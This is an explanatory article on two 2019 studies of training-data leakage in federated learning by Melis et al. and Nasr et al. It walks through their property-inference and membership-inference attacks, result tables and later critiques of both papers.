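# Two 2019 studies of how federated learning leaks training data: Melis et al. and Nasr et al.

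## What participants share in federated learning, and what counts as a leak

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or institutions that hold it. Each participant, such as a phone, a hospital or a bank, trains the model on its own records and sends a central server only numbers that describe how the model should change. The server combines these model updates and sends back the joint model. Google researchers McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had in mind phone keyboards and photo libraries, where useful training data can include passwords and private messages.

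Two research groups measured how much those updates reveal, and both presented their work at the 2019 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song, De Cristofaro and Shmatikov (2018) asked what one participant can infer about another's training data from the updates they exchange. In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) asked what risk deep learning poses to people whose records are in the training set, and studied both federated learning and ordinary centralised training.

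### Gradient descent and one round of training

The models in both papers are neural networks, which are long formulas with adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function measures how wrong the model's answers are on a batch of records. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry shows how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Gradient descent shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with the next batch. The learning rate sets how large each shift is, and one full pass through the data is an epoch. A modest digit-reading network that McMahan and colleagues tested has 1,663,370 parameters, so each gradient contains that many numbers, all computed from the participant's own records.

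A round of federated learning goes like this:

1. The server sends the current parameters to all participants, or to a random fraction of them.
2. Each participant runs gradient descent, or computes a single gradient, on its own data.
3. Each participant sends the result to the server.
4. The server combines the results into new parameters, and the next round starts from those.

Suppose two hospitals train a model with a single parameter w, which is a guess at how many days a patient will stay. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for a patient who stayed y days is w − y. The server sends both hospitals w = 5. Hospital A samples the record of a patient who stayed 3 days and sends back the gradient 5 − 3 = 2. Hospital B samples the record of a patient who stayed 9 days and sends back 5 − 9 = −4. The server adds the two gradients to get −2 and, with a learning rate of 0.1, updates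 w to 5 − 0.1 × (−2) = 5.2.

Hospital A saw w rise by 0.2 and knows that its own gradient pushed w down by 0.2, so B's gradient must have pushed w up by 0.4. From this, A can work out that B's gradient was −4 and that B's patient stayed 9 days.

Real gradients are rarely this easy to decode, because a batch may hold dozens of records whose effects mix. But they are still computed from the training data, and the risk was already known. McMahan and colleagues warned in a footnote to the paper that named federated learning that if a model's input is the set of words in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient correspond exactly to the words the user typed.

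### Sharing gradients and averaging models

Each hospital computed a gradient on one batch of data at a time and sent each gradient to the server in a separate message. Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov had proposed a similar scheme in 2015, and each later co-authored one of the two attack papers.

McMahan and colleagues proposed model averaging instead, to reduce communication. Each participant trains locally for at least one full pass over its data and sends its final parameters to the server, which averages them, giving more weight to participants with more records. On the digit task, with the data spread evenly, sharing one gradient per round took 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, while making five local passes in small batches each round took 20.

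Averaging also happens to reveal less. Suppose A holds stays of 3 and 7 days and B holds stays of 9 and 1. Starting again from w = 5, A's local training moves w to 4.8 and then to 5.02, while B's moves it to 5.4 and then to 4.96. The server averages 5.02 and 4.96 and sends back 4.99. Hospital A can still double the average, subtract its own 5.02 and recover B's 4.96. It cannot recover the steps in between, because other stays, such as 4 days followed by 5.5, would also have ended at 4.96. Melis and colleagues describe this as two aggregations, in which each participant merges the gradients from all its batches and the server then merges the participants' models.

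Melis and colleagues ran most of their experiments on shared gradients and some on averaged models. Nasr and colleagues used averaging in all their federated experiments, with an update after every epoch. They criticized the earlier work for assuming an update after every small batch. That accurately describes Melis and colleagues' membership attack but leaves out their averaging experiments.

An update never contains more information than the data behind it, and usually contains much less, but this does not usefully limit how much can leak. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field, uses the same point to argue for federated learning, but acknowledges that the basic scheme has no formal guarantee of privacy.

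### What each attacker can see

The server sees the most, because it receives every participant's update separately each round, unless the participants use secure aggregation, a form of encryption that shows the server only the sum. A participant receives only the joint model, but can subtract its own update to get the others' combined update, as hospital A did. With two participants, the result is exactly the other party's update, but with ten it combines nine updates, so an attacker might learn that somebody's photos show a certain person without learning whose photos they are. Melis and colleagues considered only attackers who are participants, while Nasr and colleagues tried attacks from both the participant's and the server's position.

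A passive attacker follows the rules and studies what it receives. An active attacker also changes what it sends, so that the other participants' training reveals more. A participant can do this by uploading doctored updates, and a server can also choose which version of the joint model each participant receives. The two papers use "active" for rather different behaviour. Melis and colleagues' active participant trains its local copy on an additional task and uploads the result as a well-formed update, so they still call it "honest-but-curious", the cryptographers' term for a party that obeys the protocol while snooping. Nasr and colleagues' active attacker makes the model worse on chosen records and checks whether another participant's training corrects this.

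A black-box attacker can only give the model inputs and read its outputs, as a customer of an online prediction service does. A white-box attacker also has the model's parameters and can compute gradients for any record. In *SoK*, a systematic comparison of privacy definitions, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) treat white-box access as the strongest setting because it includes everything a black-box attacker can do. Every participant in the schemes here has white-box access, because training a model requires its parameters.

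### When learning something is a leak

A model that revealed nothing about its training data would be useless, so an attacker who learns something from it has not necessarily breached anyone's privacy. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021), written as part of a dispute over the US census, gives the standard example. Medical studies show that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who hears that Mr S. smokes can conclude that his risk is raised, but the studies did not violate his privacy, because they reached their result before he was born.

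Both 2019 papers had to distinguish learning about a population from learning about the particular people in a dataset. Melis and colleagues count something as a leak only if the attacker learns more about the training inputs than about other members of the same class, where a class is one of the categories that the model sorts things into. If a gender classifier reveals what women's faces look like in general, that isn't a leak, because the finding applies equally to women whose photos weren't used. Learning that people in one participant's photos wear glasses does count, because glasses have nothing to do with the class and the model doesn't need to reveal them to classify gender.

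Nasr et al. define leakage as what an attacker can learn about the training data from a model but could not infer from other models trained on other data from the same distribution. For example, if a model trained on a second hospital's records would have revealed the same information, that information is about patients in general and doesn't count as a leak.

*Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) describes an attack in which a malicious participant reconstructs images of a class it has never seen. The attack uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network produces images and another judges them. The attacker uses the joint model as the judge and trains a generator until the joint model classifies its output as, say, a handwritten 3. It then labels those fakes as a different class and trains on them before uploading its update. To separate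 real 3s from the fakes, the victim's local training then puts finer detail about 3s into the shared parameters. This mislabelling made the reconstructed images visibly sharper. In one test with 41 participants, 40 each held photos of one person and the attacker held no data, but the generator still produced a recognisable likeness of the target.

Hitaj and colleagues concluded that collaborative learning was "fundamentally broken". Melis and colleagues disagreed, arguing that the GAN attack reveals what a class looks like but nothing specific to the training images. Handwritten 9s look much alike, so a generated 9 resembles those outside the training set as much as those in it. The same is true of faces when a class consists of one person. They saw no evidence that the GAN could tell a training image from a random member of the same class. When they ran a GAN attack on a gender classifier,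 where the members of a class do differ, it produced a generic female face from which nobody could tell whether a specific woman's photo had been used. The active version of the attack also requires one participant to own all the data for a class, and they knew of no real deployment like that.

By their own test, then, the attack doesn't count as a leak. Nasr and colleagues' test gives the same answer for the digits, since a model trained on other people's 9s would yield the same 9. For the faces, the answer depends on what "the same distribution" means. If it means other photos of Alice, they would have produced the same likeness, so no particular photo has leaked, but if it means photos of other people, they would not have, so Alice's face has leaked. Hitaj and colleagues partly anticipated the objection, writing that their results "may or may not be regarded as privacy violations". In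 their example, generic medical records tell an attacker little, but if all the generated patients have cancer, the attacker has learned what kind of patients the victim treats. Melis and colleagues seem right about what the attack recovers, but recovering it may not be harmless when the class is a single person or its contents were meant to be secret.

### Two kinds of inference, and how to score them

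Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was in the training data, such as whether a patient's file was used to train a hospital's model. If the model was trained only on people with one disease, learning that a patient's file was included reveals that the patient has the disease. Property inference means deciding whether some of the training data has a property that the model was not trained to recognise, such as whether any of the photos used to train a gender classifier show a certain person. Salem and colleagues use the term more broadly, for statistical facts about the whole distribution from which a training set is drawn, whereas Melis and colleagues apply it to a single batch or to one participant's data.

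As an example for the measures, an attack tested on 100 members of the training set and 100 non-members might label 80 of the 200 as members, 60 of them correctly.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of "member" verdicts that are correct | 60 of 80, or 0.75 |
| Recall | Share of the actual members that the attack finds | 60 of 100, or 0.60 |
| Attack accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are correct, on a set that is half members; chance is 50% | 60 members and 80 non-members out of 200, or 70% |
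| AUC | Probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one; chance is 0.5 | The member scores higher in 90 of 100 random pairs: 0.90 |

Melis and colleagues report AUC for property inference and precision for membership inference, where their method gives only a yes or no. Nasr and colleagues mostly report attack accuracy. An AUC of 0.9 is not equivalent to an accuracy of 90%, so the papers' headline figures cannot be ranked against each other.

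Precision needs particular care because it depends on how rare members are. If the attack in the table were run on 100 members and 10,000 non-members, it would still identify 60 members, but it would also wrongly label about 2,000 non-members as members. Precision would drop from 75% to about 3%.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how certain an attack is about individual records. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, compare an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest with one that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first is useful to an attacker. They also report a real attack, a simple one with 60% accuracy, that was right only 48% of the time about the records it was most confident were members. They recommend measuring how many members an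 attack finds while wrongly flagging very few non-members, for instance at most one in a thousand. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes this as the primary measure in recent work. Both 2019 papers predate that recommendation. Nasr and colleagues did plot the trade-off between correctly and wrongly flagged records for a few classes of image, but an accuracy of 75% in their tables could mean near-certainty about some records or a modest edge on all of them.

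## Melis et al.: inferring unrelated properties of the training data from updates

In all of Melis and colleagues' experiments, the attacker is a participant that subtracts its own update from the change in the joint model. Most of the experiments have only one other participant, the target, so the remainder is exactly the update the target computed from its data.

### Which words were in the batch

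A model that takes text or locations as input usually starts with an embedding layer, a table with one row of numbers for each word or place in its vocabulary. To process a review, the model looks up the rows for the words in that review. The other rows have no effect on the loss, so their gradient is zero. Anyone who sees the gradient for a batch can therefore list the words in it by checking which rows are not zero.

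McMahan and colleagues had already warned of this kind of leak, and Melis and colleagues turned it into a membership test. If every word of a record appears on the list for a batch, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

Suppose a batch consists of two reviews, "the nurse was kind" and "long wait for parking". The attacker gets a list of the eight words, but not their order or which review each came from. "The nurse was kind" passes the test, and "the doctor was rude" fails because "doctor" and "rude" aren't on the list. But "the wait was long" also passes, although it isn't in the batch.

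A review that was in the batch always passes, because all its words were in the batch too. Recall is therefore perfect, and the only errors are false positives like the last review. Larger batches produce more false positives, because a longer word list is more likely to include every word of a review that wasn't in the batch.

Melis and colleagues ran the test on two datasets, splitting each evenly between the attacker and the target. One contained Yelp reviews of healthcare providers, and the joint model learned to predict the review score. The other contained the FourSquare check-ins of 15,548 people in New York City, and the model learned to predict a person's gender from the places they visited.

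| Dataset | Batch size | Precision | Non-members that pass for every 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 32 | 0.92 | about 9 |
| Yelp | 64 | 0.84 | about 19 |
| Yelp | 128 | 0.75 | about 33 |
| Yelp | 256 | 0.66 | about 52 |
| Yelp | 512 | 0.62 | about 61 |
| FourSquare | 100 | 0.99 | about 1 |
| FourSquare | 200 | 0.98 | about 2 |
| FourSquare | 500 | 0.91 | about 10 |
| FourSquare | 1,000 | 0.76 | about 32 |
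| FourSquare | 2,000 | 0.62 | about 61 |

The test holds up better on FourSquare, probably because the places two people visit overlap less than the words in two reviews. Melis and colleagues don't report how many non-members they tested, and an attacker who mostly checks people who aren't in the data would get lower precision.

Later researchers recovered whole texts instead of word lists. Gupta, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models*, used a language model to arrange the words from the same list into sentences, and their attack worked on batches of up to 128 sentences. Freezing the embedding layer blocked it, but Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *DAGER*, recovered entire batches almost word for word from the gradients of other layers. Their method also works on LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the embeddings frozen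 and trains only small added matrices, but usually only when the batch contains no more than a few dozen words. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026), in *MineGrad*, removed that limit and also recovered images, although their attack requires a malicious server that sends out a doctored model.

### Training a classifier on gradients

Photos have no vocabulary to recover from the updates, so Melis and colleagues used a different method. They trained a second model to recognise from a gradient whether the photos used to compute it had a particular property. For example, the joint model might classify gender, while the attacker wants to know whether the people in the target's photos wear sunglasses.

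1. The attacker collects its own photos, some with sunglasses and some without. They have to come from the same class as the target's photos but can show different people.
2. In each round, the attacker takes the current joint model and computes one gradient on a batch with sunglasses and another on a batch without. It labels both.
3. Once it has enough labelled gradients, it trains a property classifier to tell the two kinds apart.
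4. It feeds the target's update into this classifier and gets a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the batch is to contain sunglasses.

To infer a property of the target's whole dataset, the attacker averages the property classifier's scores over all rounds. The classifier is a relatively simple model. For photos, a random forest of 50 decision trees worked best, and training took less than a minute on average.

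The attack works because gradients depend on the features that the network computes from its inputs. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for a weight is the weight's input multiplied by the error passed back from the layer above. For example, a unit might output 3 for faces with sunglasses and 0 for other faces. If the error is 0.2, the gradient for a weight that takes this output as its input is 0.6 for a face with sunglasses and 0 for a face without. Few units respond to a single feature this neatly, but the property classifier can combine evidence from the whole gradient.

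### Faces, reviewers and arrivals

The main test used Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of 13,233 photos. Half of the target's batches contained only photos with the property the attacker was trying to infer, and the other half contained none. While the joint model learned to classify gender, the attacker identified the batches of people labelled as black with an AUC of 1.0. The correlation between the two labels was −0.005, so the attacker could not have inferred race from gender. Across sixteen combinations of main task and property, the lowest AUC was 0.91.

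A property is easy to detect when everyone in the batch has it, but few real batches are like that. In a harder test, Melis and colleagues mixed photos of one person with photos of other people and tried to detect that person. They did this for five people from the FaceScrub dataset. For three of the five, AUC was above 0.8 even when that person's photos made up only half of the batch.

Text leaked more. The attacker tried to recognise the ten most prolific reviewers in a Yelp dataset while the joint model learned to predict review scores. The attacker's AUC was above 0.95 for all ten, even when the reviewer had written just 30% of the batch. On the healthcare reviews, the attacker could tell almost perfectly which kind of doctor the reviews were about. This is less surprising because the embedding layer reveals words such as "pregnancy" and "LASIK".

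An attacker can also track the scores over time. Melis and colleagues arranged the target's photos so that two people each appeared only during certain stretches of training. Each person's scores were high during those stretches, while the scores for a third person who never appeared stayed very low. Timing can make a leak worse because if a new face shows up right after a participant uploads photos from a trip, the attacker may be able to guess who went along.

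These inferences don't require the model to have memorised its training data. On a small set of reviews written by students, the attacker inferred the author's gender with an AUC of 0.98 after only two epochs, while the joint model did well on texts it hadn't seen.

### Why the model learns things its task doesn't need

Melis and colleagues attribute this leakage to neural networks learning to separate their inputs by many features, including ones that are useless for the task. To show this, they plotted in two dimensions how each layer of the gender classifier represented the photos. The photos clustered by race in the lower layers and by gender only in the layer near the output.

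The maps cover only one pair of labels, so they illustrate the explanation more than they prove it. But the explanation fits the attack's failures as well as its successes, because if a network doesn't separate photos by some property, its gradients reveal little about that property. According to Princeton CITP's blog post about the research, *What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?*, the leakage has no visible effect on the model's test accuracy. Participants who check only accuracy would have no reason to suspect it.

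### Teaching the joint model to leak

The active attacker tries to make the joint model better at separating data with the property from data without it. It adds a second output to its local copy of the model and trains the copy on both the main task and the property, for instance recognising gender and recognising Alice. It then uploads the update. When other participants train the altered joint model, their gradients differ more clearly depending on whether Alice is in the batch.

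Melis and colleagues give the attacker's loss as

combined loss = α × (main-task loss) + (1 − α) × (property loss)

This formula doesn't match Melis and colleagues' description of the experiment. In the formula, α is the weight on the main task, so α = 1 would be ordinary training and α = 0 would ignore the main task. But they describe α = 0 as the passive attack and report that AUC rises with α. The final version published at the symposium has the same mismatch. Most likely the experiment used α as the weight on the property, and the formula swaps the two weights.

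The experiment was small. It had two participants, and the attacker looked for one person, whose photos made up half of a single batch. AUC increased with α, and at α = 0.7 that person's photos formed a tighter cluster in the model's last layer than under the passive attack. Melis and colleagues didn't try the active attack with more than two participants.

### More participants, averaged models and missing names

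With more participants, the target's gradient becomes one term in a sum. Melis and colleagues tested groups of 4 to 30, a range chosen to match collaborations between hospitals or research institutions. Only the attacker and the target had data with the property, so the other participants' updates could weaken the signal but not produce a similar one. In two tests on faces, AUC was still around 0.8 with 12 participants and fell as the number grew. Some Yelp reviewers remained easy to recognise even with 30 participants, probably because they used unusual combinations of words.

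Model averaging makes the attack even harder, because each participant's update combines the effects of all its batches. The attacker has to imitate the whole process by training locally on data with and without the property, then learn to tell the two sets of aggregated results apart.

Melis and colleagues tried this on four faces from FaceScrub, with three or five participants. When the person was present, 80% of the target's photos were of them. For two of the faces, the scores were much higher in the eight trials with the person than in the eight without. The attack failed for the other two faces. Neither was among the three that the attacker could detect well in half-filled batches, so some faces may be harder to find.

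The need for auxiliary data also limits who can use the attack and for what. Photos labelled with glasses or gender are easy to find, but to detect Alice the attacker needs photos of her, and to recognise a reviewer it needs a good sample of that reviewer's writing. The attacker can check a suspicion about someone it already has in mind, but it can't use the attack to reconstruct a stranger's face.

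With more than two participants, the attacker also has to work out whose photos show Alice. Outside information can help, such as knowing which participant is friends with Alice or noticing that she appeared when a new participant joined. Melis and colleagues simulated such an arrival under model averaging. The target joined after 250 rounds with photos of one person, and the attacker's scores immediately rose from around 0 to almost 1. Melis and colleagues also argue that a leak can breach privacy even if nobody can trace it to a participant, since a list of visited places may be enough to reveal someone's address or religion.

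### Whether the attacks work in realistic training

In their December 2018 preprint, Nasr and colleagues wrote that these attacks don't work with realistic federated training procedures. That claim was too strong, because Melis and colleagues had detected two faces under model averaging, which is the standard procedure. The 2020 revision leaves the sentence out.

The revision still criticises the membership test for working only on models with explicit word embeddings and very small batches. The point about embeddings is correct. The point about batch size is less fair to the FourSquare results, where precision was 0.91 with batches of 500. But Melis and colleagues report no membership results under model averaging. The test would probably do badly there, because each update would reveal the vocabulary of a participant's entire dataset and many non-members would pass the test.

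The property attack has a similar but milder problem. It worked under averaging, but the tests had at most five participants and a target whose photos nearly all showed the same person. Every participant also contributed in every round, whereas large systems pick a random subset each time. *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning*, a 2023 survey, notes that random selection weakens property inference because the data behind the updates keeps changing.

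However, random selection can help an attacker tell whose record it is. If signs of a record appear only in rounds that include clinic B, the record is probably B's. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, developed this idea into an attack that treats each round as an equation whose unknowns are the participants' contributions. They could work out which participants had trained on a given record using only the summed updates and knowledge of who had taken part in each round.

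There is little direct evidence about larger systems. In a footnote to *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) report that the attacks from both 2019 papers were ineffective on a word-prediction task with a large set of Reddit comments. The models also didn't converge, so it's hard to say whether the attacks failed because of the size of the task. Nasr and colleagues' federated experiments had between two and five participants, so they were no more realistic in this respect than the work they criticised.

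### Properties of datasets and properties of people

Domingo-Ferrer (2025) objects on different grounds in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* He argues that property inference poses no significant privacy risk even when it succeeds, because it reveals a general fact about a dataset and nothing about any particular person in it. His examples include whether a classifier's training images were noisy and whether an image generator learned mainly from pictures of white men. Facts like these might still embarrass the company that made the model.

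He makes an exception for federated learning when a participant's data describes only one or a few people. If a phone trains on its owner's health measurements, a property of the dataset is also a property of the owner.

That exception covers much of what federated learning was designed for, such as phone keyboards and photo libraries. The three attacks that Domingo-Ferrer discusses all target properties of a finished model's entire training set. The attacker in Melis et al. looks for properties of a single batch or one participant's data, so whatever is inferred describes fewer people.

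His argument is more convincing for a hospital with thousands of patients, because learning that some of them wear glasses doesn't tell an attacker which ones. The hospital might still object, and Kerkouche and colleagues note that companies often want to keep any information about their training data secret, even facts that aren't about individual records. But the risk to individuals also depends on which property the attacker is looking for. In several experiments, Melis and colleagues look for a particular person's face or a particular reviewer's writing, and finding either identifies somebody, however many other people are in the dataset.

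## Nasr et al.: telling from gradients whether a record was used in training

Melis and colleagues' membership test works only on models with an embedding layer, but Nasr and colleagues designed an attack for neural networks in general. Their attack relies on how gradient descent changes a model's gradients on the records it trains on.

### Why training leaves a trace

As gradient descent fits the model to a record, the gradient for that record shrinks towards zero, but training does not drive down the gradients of records outside the training set. An attacker with the model's parameters can compute the gradient for any record they already have and check whether it is unusually small.

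Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, shows the effect. The model multiplies each number in the input x by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability p that the label is 1. For a record whose label really is 1, the loss is −ln p and the gradient is

gradient = −(1 − p) × x

The gradient's size is therefore (1 − p) times the size of x. Suppose two patients' records both have size 10. The model was trained on the first record and assigns it p = 0.99, so the gradient has size 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The model was not trained on the second and assigns it p = 0.6, so the gradient has size 0.4 × 10 = 4, forty times larger.

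A small gradient doesn't prove membership, because a model trained without a very typical patient's record might still give that patient p = 0.99. In logistic regression, the attacker learns nothing new from the gradient, since anyone who knows x and p can work it out. In a deep network, the gradient also depends on what the hidden layers compute from the record. Nasr and colleagues argue that when a gradient has millions of entries and the training set is much smaller than that, the gradients must differ between members and non-members, even if the model's predictions don't. They found that in a model trained on shopping records, the gradients for members shrank from epoch to epoch, while those for non-members did not.

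### The attack network

The attacker trains a second neural network to tell whether a record was used in training. For each record, this network receives the gradient and the output of every layer, the final prediction, the loss and the correct label. Separate components process these inputs, and a last component combines the results into one score. In federated learning, the attacker computes the inputs for several versions of the joint model and gives them all to the network together, so it can also learn from how they change.

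In the main experiments, the attacker already knows half of the training set and uses those records, plus some it knows were not in the training set, as labelled examples. This is a strong assumption, but the attack doesn't depend heavily on it. Against AlexNet, an image classifier trained on 50,000 pictures, the attack's accuracy was 75.1% when the attacker knew 25,000 of them and 73.2% when it knew 10,000.

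Nasr and colleagues also tried an unsupervised attacker, who has a mixture of members and non-members but doesn't know which are which. This attacker trains one network to compress signals such as the loss and the gradient's size into a single number, and another to reconstruct the signals from that number. The attacker then splits the records into two clusters by that number and labels the cluster with the smaller gradients as members. This attack was at most 3.1 points less accurate than the supervised one. They tested it only on finished models, not during federated training.

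### Results on finished models

The first experiments targeted five models that had finished training. Nasr and colleagues downloaded three image classifiers from a public repository, all trained on CIFAR100, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in 100 classes. They trained the other two models themselves, one on Texas hospital discharge records and one on customers' shopping histories.

| Target model | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on test data | Black-box attack | Attack with layer outputs | Attack with gradients |
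|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99% | 44% | 74.2% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| ResNet | 89% | 73% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| DenseNet | 100% | 82% | 67.7% | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Texas hospital records | 81.6% | 52% | 63.0% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Shopping records | 100% | 80% | 67.6% | 67.6% | 73.4% |

Hidden-layer outputs added almost nothing. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to the early layers picking out simple features, which look much the same for members and non-members, and to the later layers revealing only what is already visible in the prediction. Gradients added 0.9 points on AlexNet, 2.1 on ResNet and 6.6 on DenseNet.

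The gain on DenseNet looks much bigger in the paper's introduction, where Nasr and colleagues give the black-box accuracy as 54.5% instead of 67.7%. The lower figure is probably a mistake, because a trained black-box attack should do better than the very crude one of labeling a record as a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. On DenseNet, the crude attack would be right about all the members and 18% of the non-members, which gives an accuracy of 59% by a formula in *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019).

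Nasr and colleagues conclude that even "well-generalized" models leak information about their training data, but DenseNet is a doubtful example of such a model. It was the most accurate of their CIFAR100 models on new images, yet its accuracy on them was 18 percentage points lower than on its training data. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, treat any gap above 10 points as clear overfitting, a threshold they call permissive.

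The gap doesn't fully explain the attack's accuracy. ResNet's gap was 16 points, almost as large as DenseNet's, but the gradient attack was ten points less accurate against ResNet. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since DenseNet has 25.6 million parameters and ResNet has 1.7 million. That is plausible, but the models differ in other ways too, such as that only DenseNet fitted its training data perfectly.

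### Attacks during federated training

In the federated experiments, four participants trained a joint model. The server attacked each participant separately, while a participant could only try to infer whether a record belonged to any of the other three.

| Target model | Participant, passive | Participant, gradient ascent | Server, passive | Server, gradient ascent | Server, isolation | Server, both |
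|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 73.1% | 76.3% | 85.1% | 88.2% | 89.0% | 92.1% |
| DenseNet | 72.2% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 82.1% | 84.3% | 87.3% |
| Texas hospital records | 62.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 69.5% | 69.3% | 71.7% |
| Shopping records | 65.8% | 69.8% | 72.4% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 82.5% |

Gradient ascent is training in reverse. The attacker picks a target record and changes the parameters so that the model gets worse on it:

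new parameters = old parameters + γ × (gradient for the target record)

Here γ sets the strength of the attacker's push. Suppose the joint model gives a patient's correct diagnosis a probability of 0.9 and the attacker pushes this down to 0.5. If another hospital has the patient's record in its training data, its local training will quickly raise the probability again. Otherwise, no hospital's training specifically corrects the drop, which grows as the attacker repeats the push in later rounds.

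Only the server can isolate a participant. It leaves the other participants' parameters out of what it sends the target, so the target in effect trains alone. The target's model then keeps more information about its own records, because it is no longer averaged with the others. On DenseNet, isolation and gradient ascent together raised the accuracy of the server's attack from 79.2% to 87.3%.

The choice of which epochs to observe affected accuracy more than either trick did. Nasr and colleagues had limited computing power, so their server examined only five epochs of each training run. Its attack on AlexNet was 57.4% accurate when those epochs came from epochs 5 to 25, and 85.1% accurate when they came from epochs 100 to 300. They suggest that a model first learns features common to the whole dataset and only later fits unusual records.

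A participant's attack becomes less accurate as the number of participants grows. On AlexNet, its accuracy was 89.0% with two participants, 78.1% with three and 67.2% with five. Nasr and colleagues report 76.7% for four participants in this experiment but 73.1% in the main results, and they don't explain the difference.

### How far to trust the federated figures

CIFAR100 is too small to give each participant separate data. Each trained on 30,000 images, so four participants needed 120,000 from a collection of 60,000. The average image belonged to at least two participants, which probably made members easier to detect because several participants' training reinforced each shared image's effect on the model. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge the overlap for the participant's attack and write that all the other experiments used separate data. But CIFAR100 can't supply four separate sets of that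 size, so the server experiments must have used either smaller sets or some overlapping data. The hospital and shopping data didn't overlap, and a passive participant's accuracy there was only 62.4% and 65.8%.

The attacker used gradient ascent on only 100 members and 100 non-members. With 200 records, an accuracy of 77% has a margin of error of about six points either way, which is larger than the 3.2 to 4.5 points that gradient ascent added to the participant's accuracy. Any one of these gains could be chance, but accuracy rose in all four cases. Later work also supports the method. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) uses gradient ascent as a baseline for a newer attack and reports that gradient ascent was 82.6% accurate on the Texas data, compared with 64.3% for a passive attack.

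Two other choices favoured the attacker. Nasr and colleagues kept whichever version of the attack network did best on the test records, which tends to inflate accuracy slightly. The federated attacker also knew half of the target's training records, which a server normally wouldn't.

### Whether parameters reveal more than the loss

Sablayrolles and colleagues challenged the idea behind the attack. They derived that the best possible membership attack needs only the model's loss on the record, so gradients and parameters add nothing. Their proof assumes that training is partly random and produces parameters θ with a probability that depends only on the training loss:

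probability of θ ∝ exp(−(total loss on the training records) ÷ T)

T is a "temperature" that sets how random the training is. Under this assumption, adding a record to the training set multiplies the probability of θ by exp(−loss on that record ÷ T) and then rescales everything so that the probabilities still add up to one. An attacker who compares how probable the observed parameters are with and without the record finds that the terms for all the other records cancel, which leaves

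(probability with the record) ÷ (probability without it) = exp((τ − loss on the record) ÷ T)

The threshold τ is roughly the record's typical loss in models that did not train on it. For example, suppose T is 1 and the record's loss in the model under attack is 0.1. If models that never saw the record typically have a loss of 2 on it, the observed parameters are about 6.7 times as probable with the record in the training data as without it. If those models also have a loss of 0.1, the attacker learns nothing. The attacker has to estimate τ, but needs only the record's loss from the model under attack.

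Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reply that the assumption doesn't hold for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. It suits a procedure that adds carefully chosen noise and takes ever smaller steps, whereas ordinary training stops after a finite number of steps that don't shrink to zero. In their analysis, the probability of the final parameters also depends on the gradient and on how sharply the loss curves around the point where training ends. An optimal attack would therefore need the parameters to estimate how far the record would pull them and whether the rest of the training data pulls in the same direction.

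They used this to build the Inverse Hessian Attack, named after the matrix that describes the curvature, and compared it with LiRA, a black-box attack by Carlini and colleagues. LiRA trains many imitation models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles more. On shopping records, the new attack's AUC was 0.703 and LiRA's was 0.644. When each attack wrongly flagged one non-member in a thousand, the new attack found 7.5% of the members and LiRA found 1%. The gain was much smaller on pictures of clothing, and LiRA did better on handwritten digits.

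The attack also assumes that the attacker knows every training record except the one in question. On a smaller set of shopping records, it found 19% of members at the same false-positive rate. This fell to 4.2% when the attacker knew 90% of the other records and to 1.6% when the attacker knew 80%, the latter below LiRA's 2.8%. The matrix also takes so much computation that Suri and colleagues tested only small networks. They recommend the method for auditing models, not as a practical attack.

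Nasr and colleagues' own results don't settle the question, because their black-box attack may have been weak. On AlexNet, the crude rule of labelling every correctly classified image as a member would correctly label 99% of members and 56% of non-members, for an accuracy of 77.5%, higher than even their gradient attack achieved. On the Texas data, the rule would score 64.8%, above their black-box attack but below the one with gradients. Some of the improvement they credit to gradients might therefore be available from the outputs alone. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) still describes black-box attacks as nearly as effective as white-box ones.

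The dispute matters less for federated learning, because both proofs are about a single finished model. Even if the loss is all an attacker needs from each model, participants receive a new version every round and can track how the loss changes. The server also sees each participant's own model before averaging. A customer who can only query the finished model sees neither the earlier versions nor the participants' individual models.

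### Whether the attack is practical

White-box attacks require access to a model's parameters, which participants in federated learning always have. Jebreel and colleagues call these attacks "often unfeasible" because real attackers usually lack that access, which is a fair point about a model behind an online service. Their review covers only black-box attacks on classifiers, so it doesn't examine the federated case.

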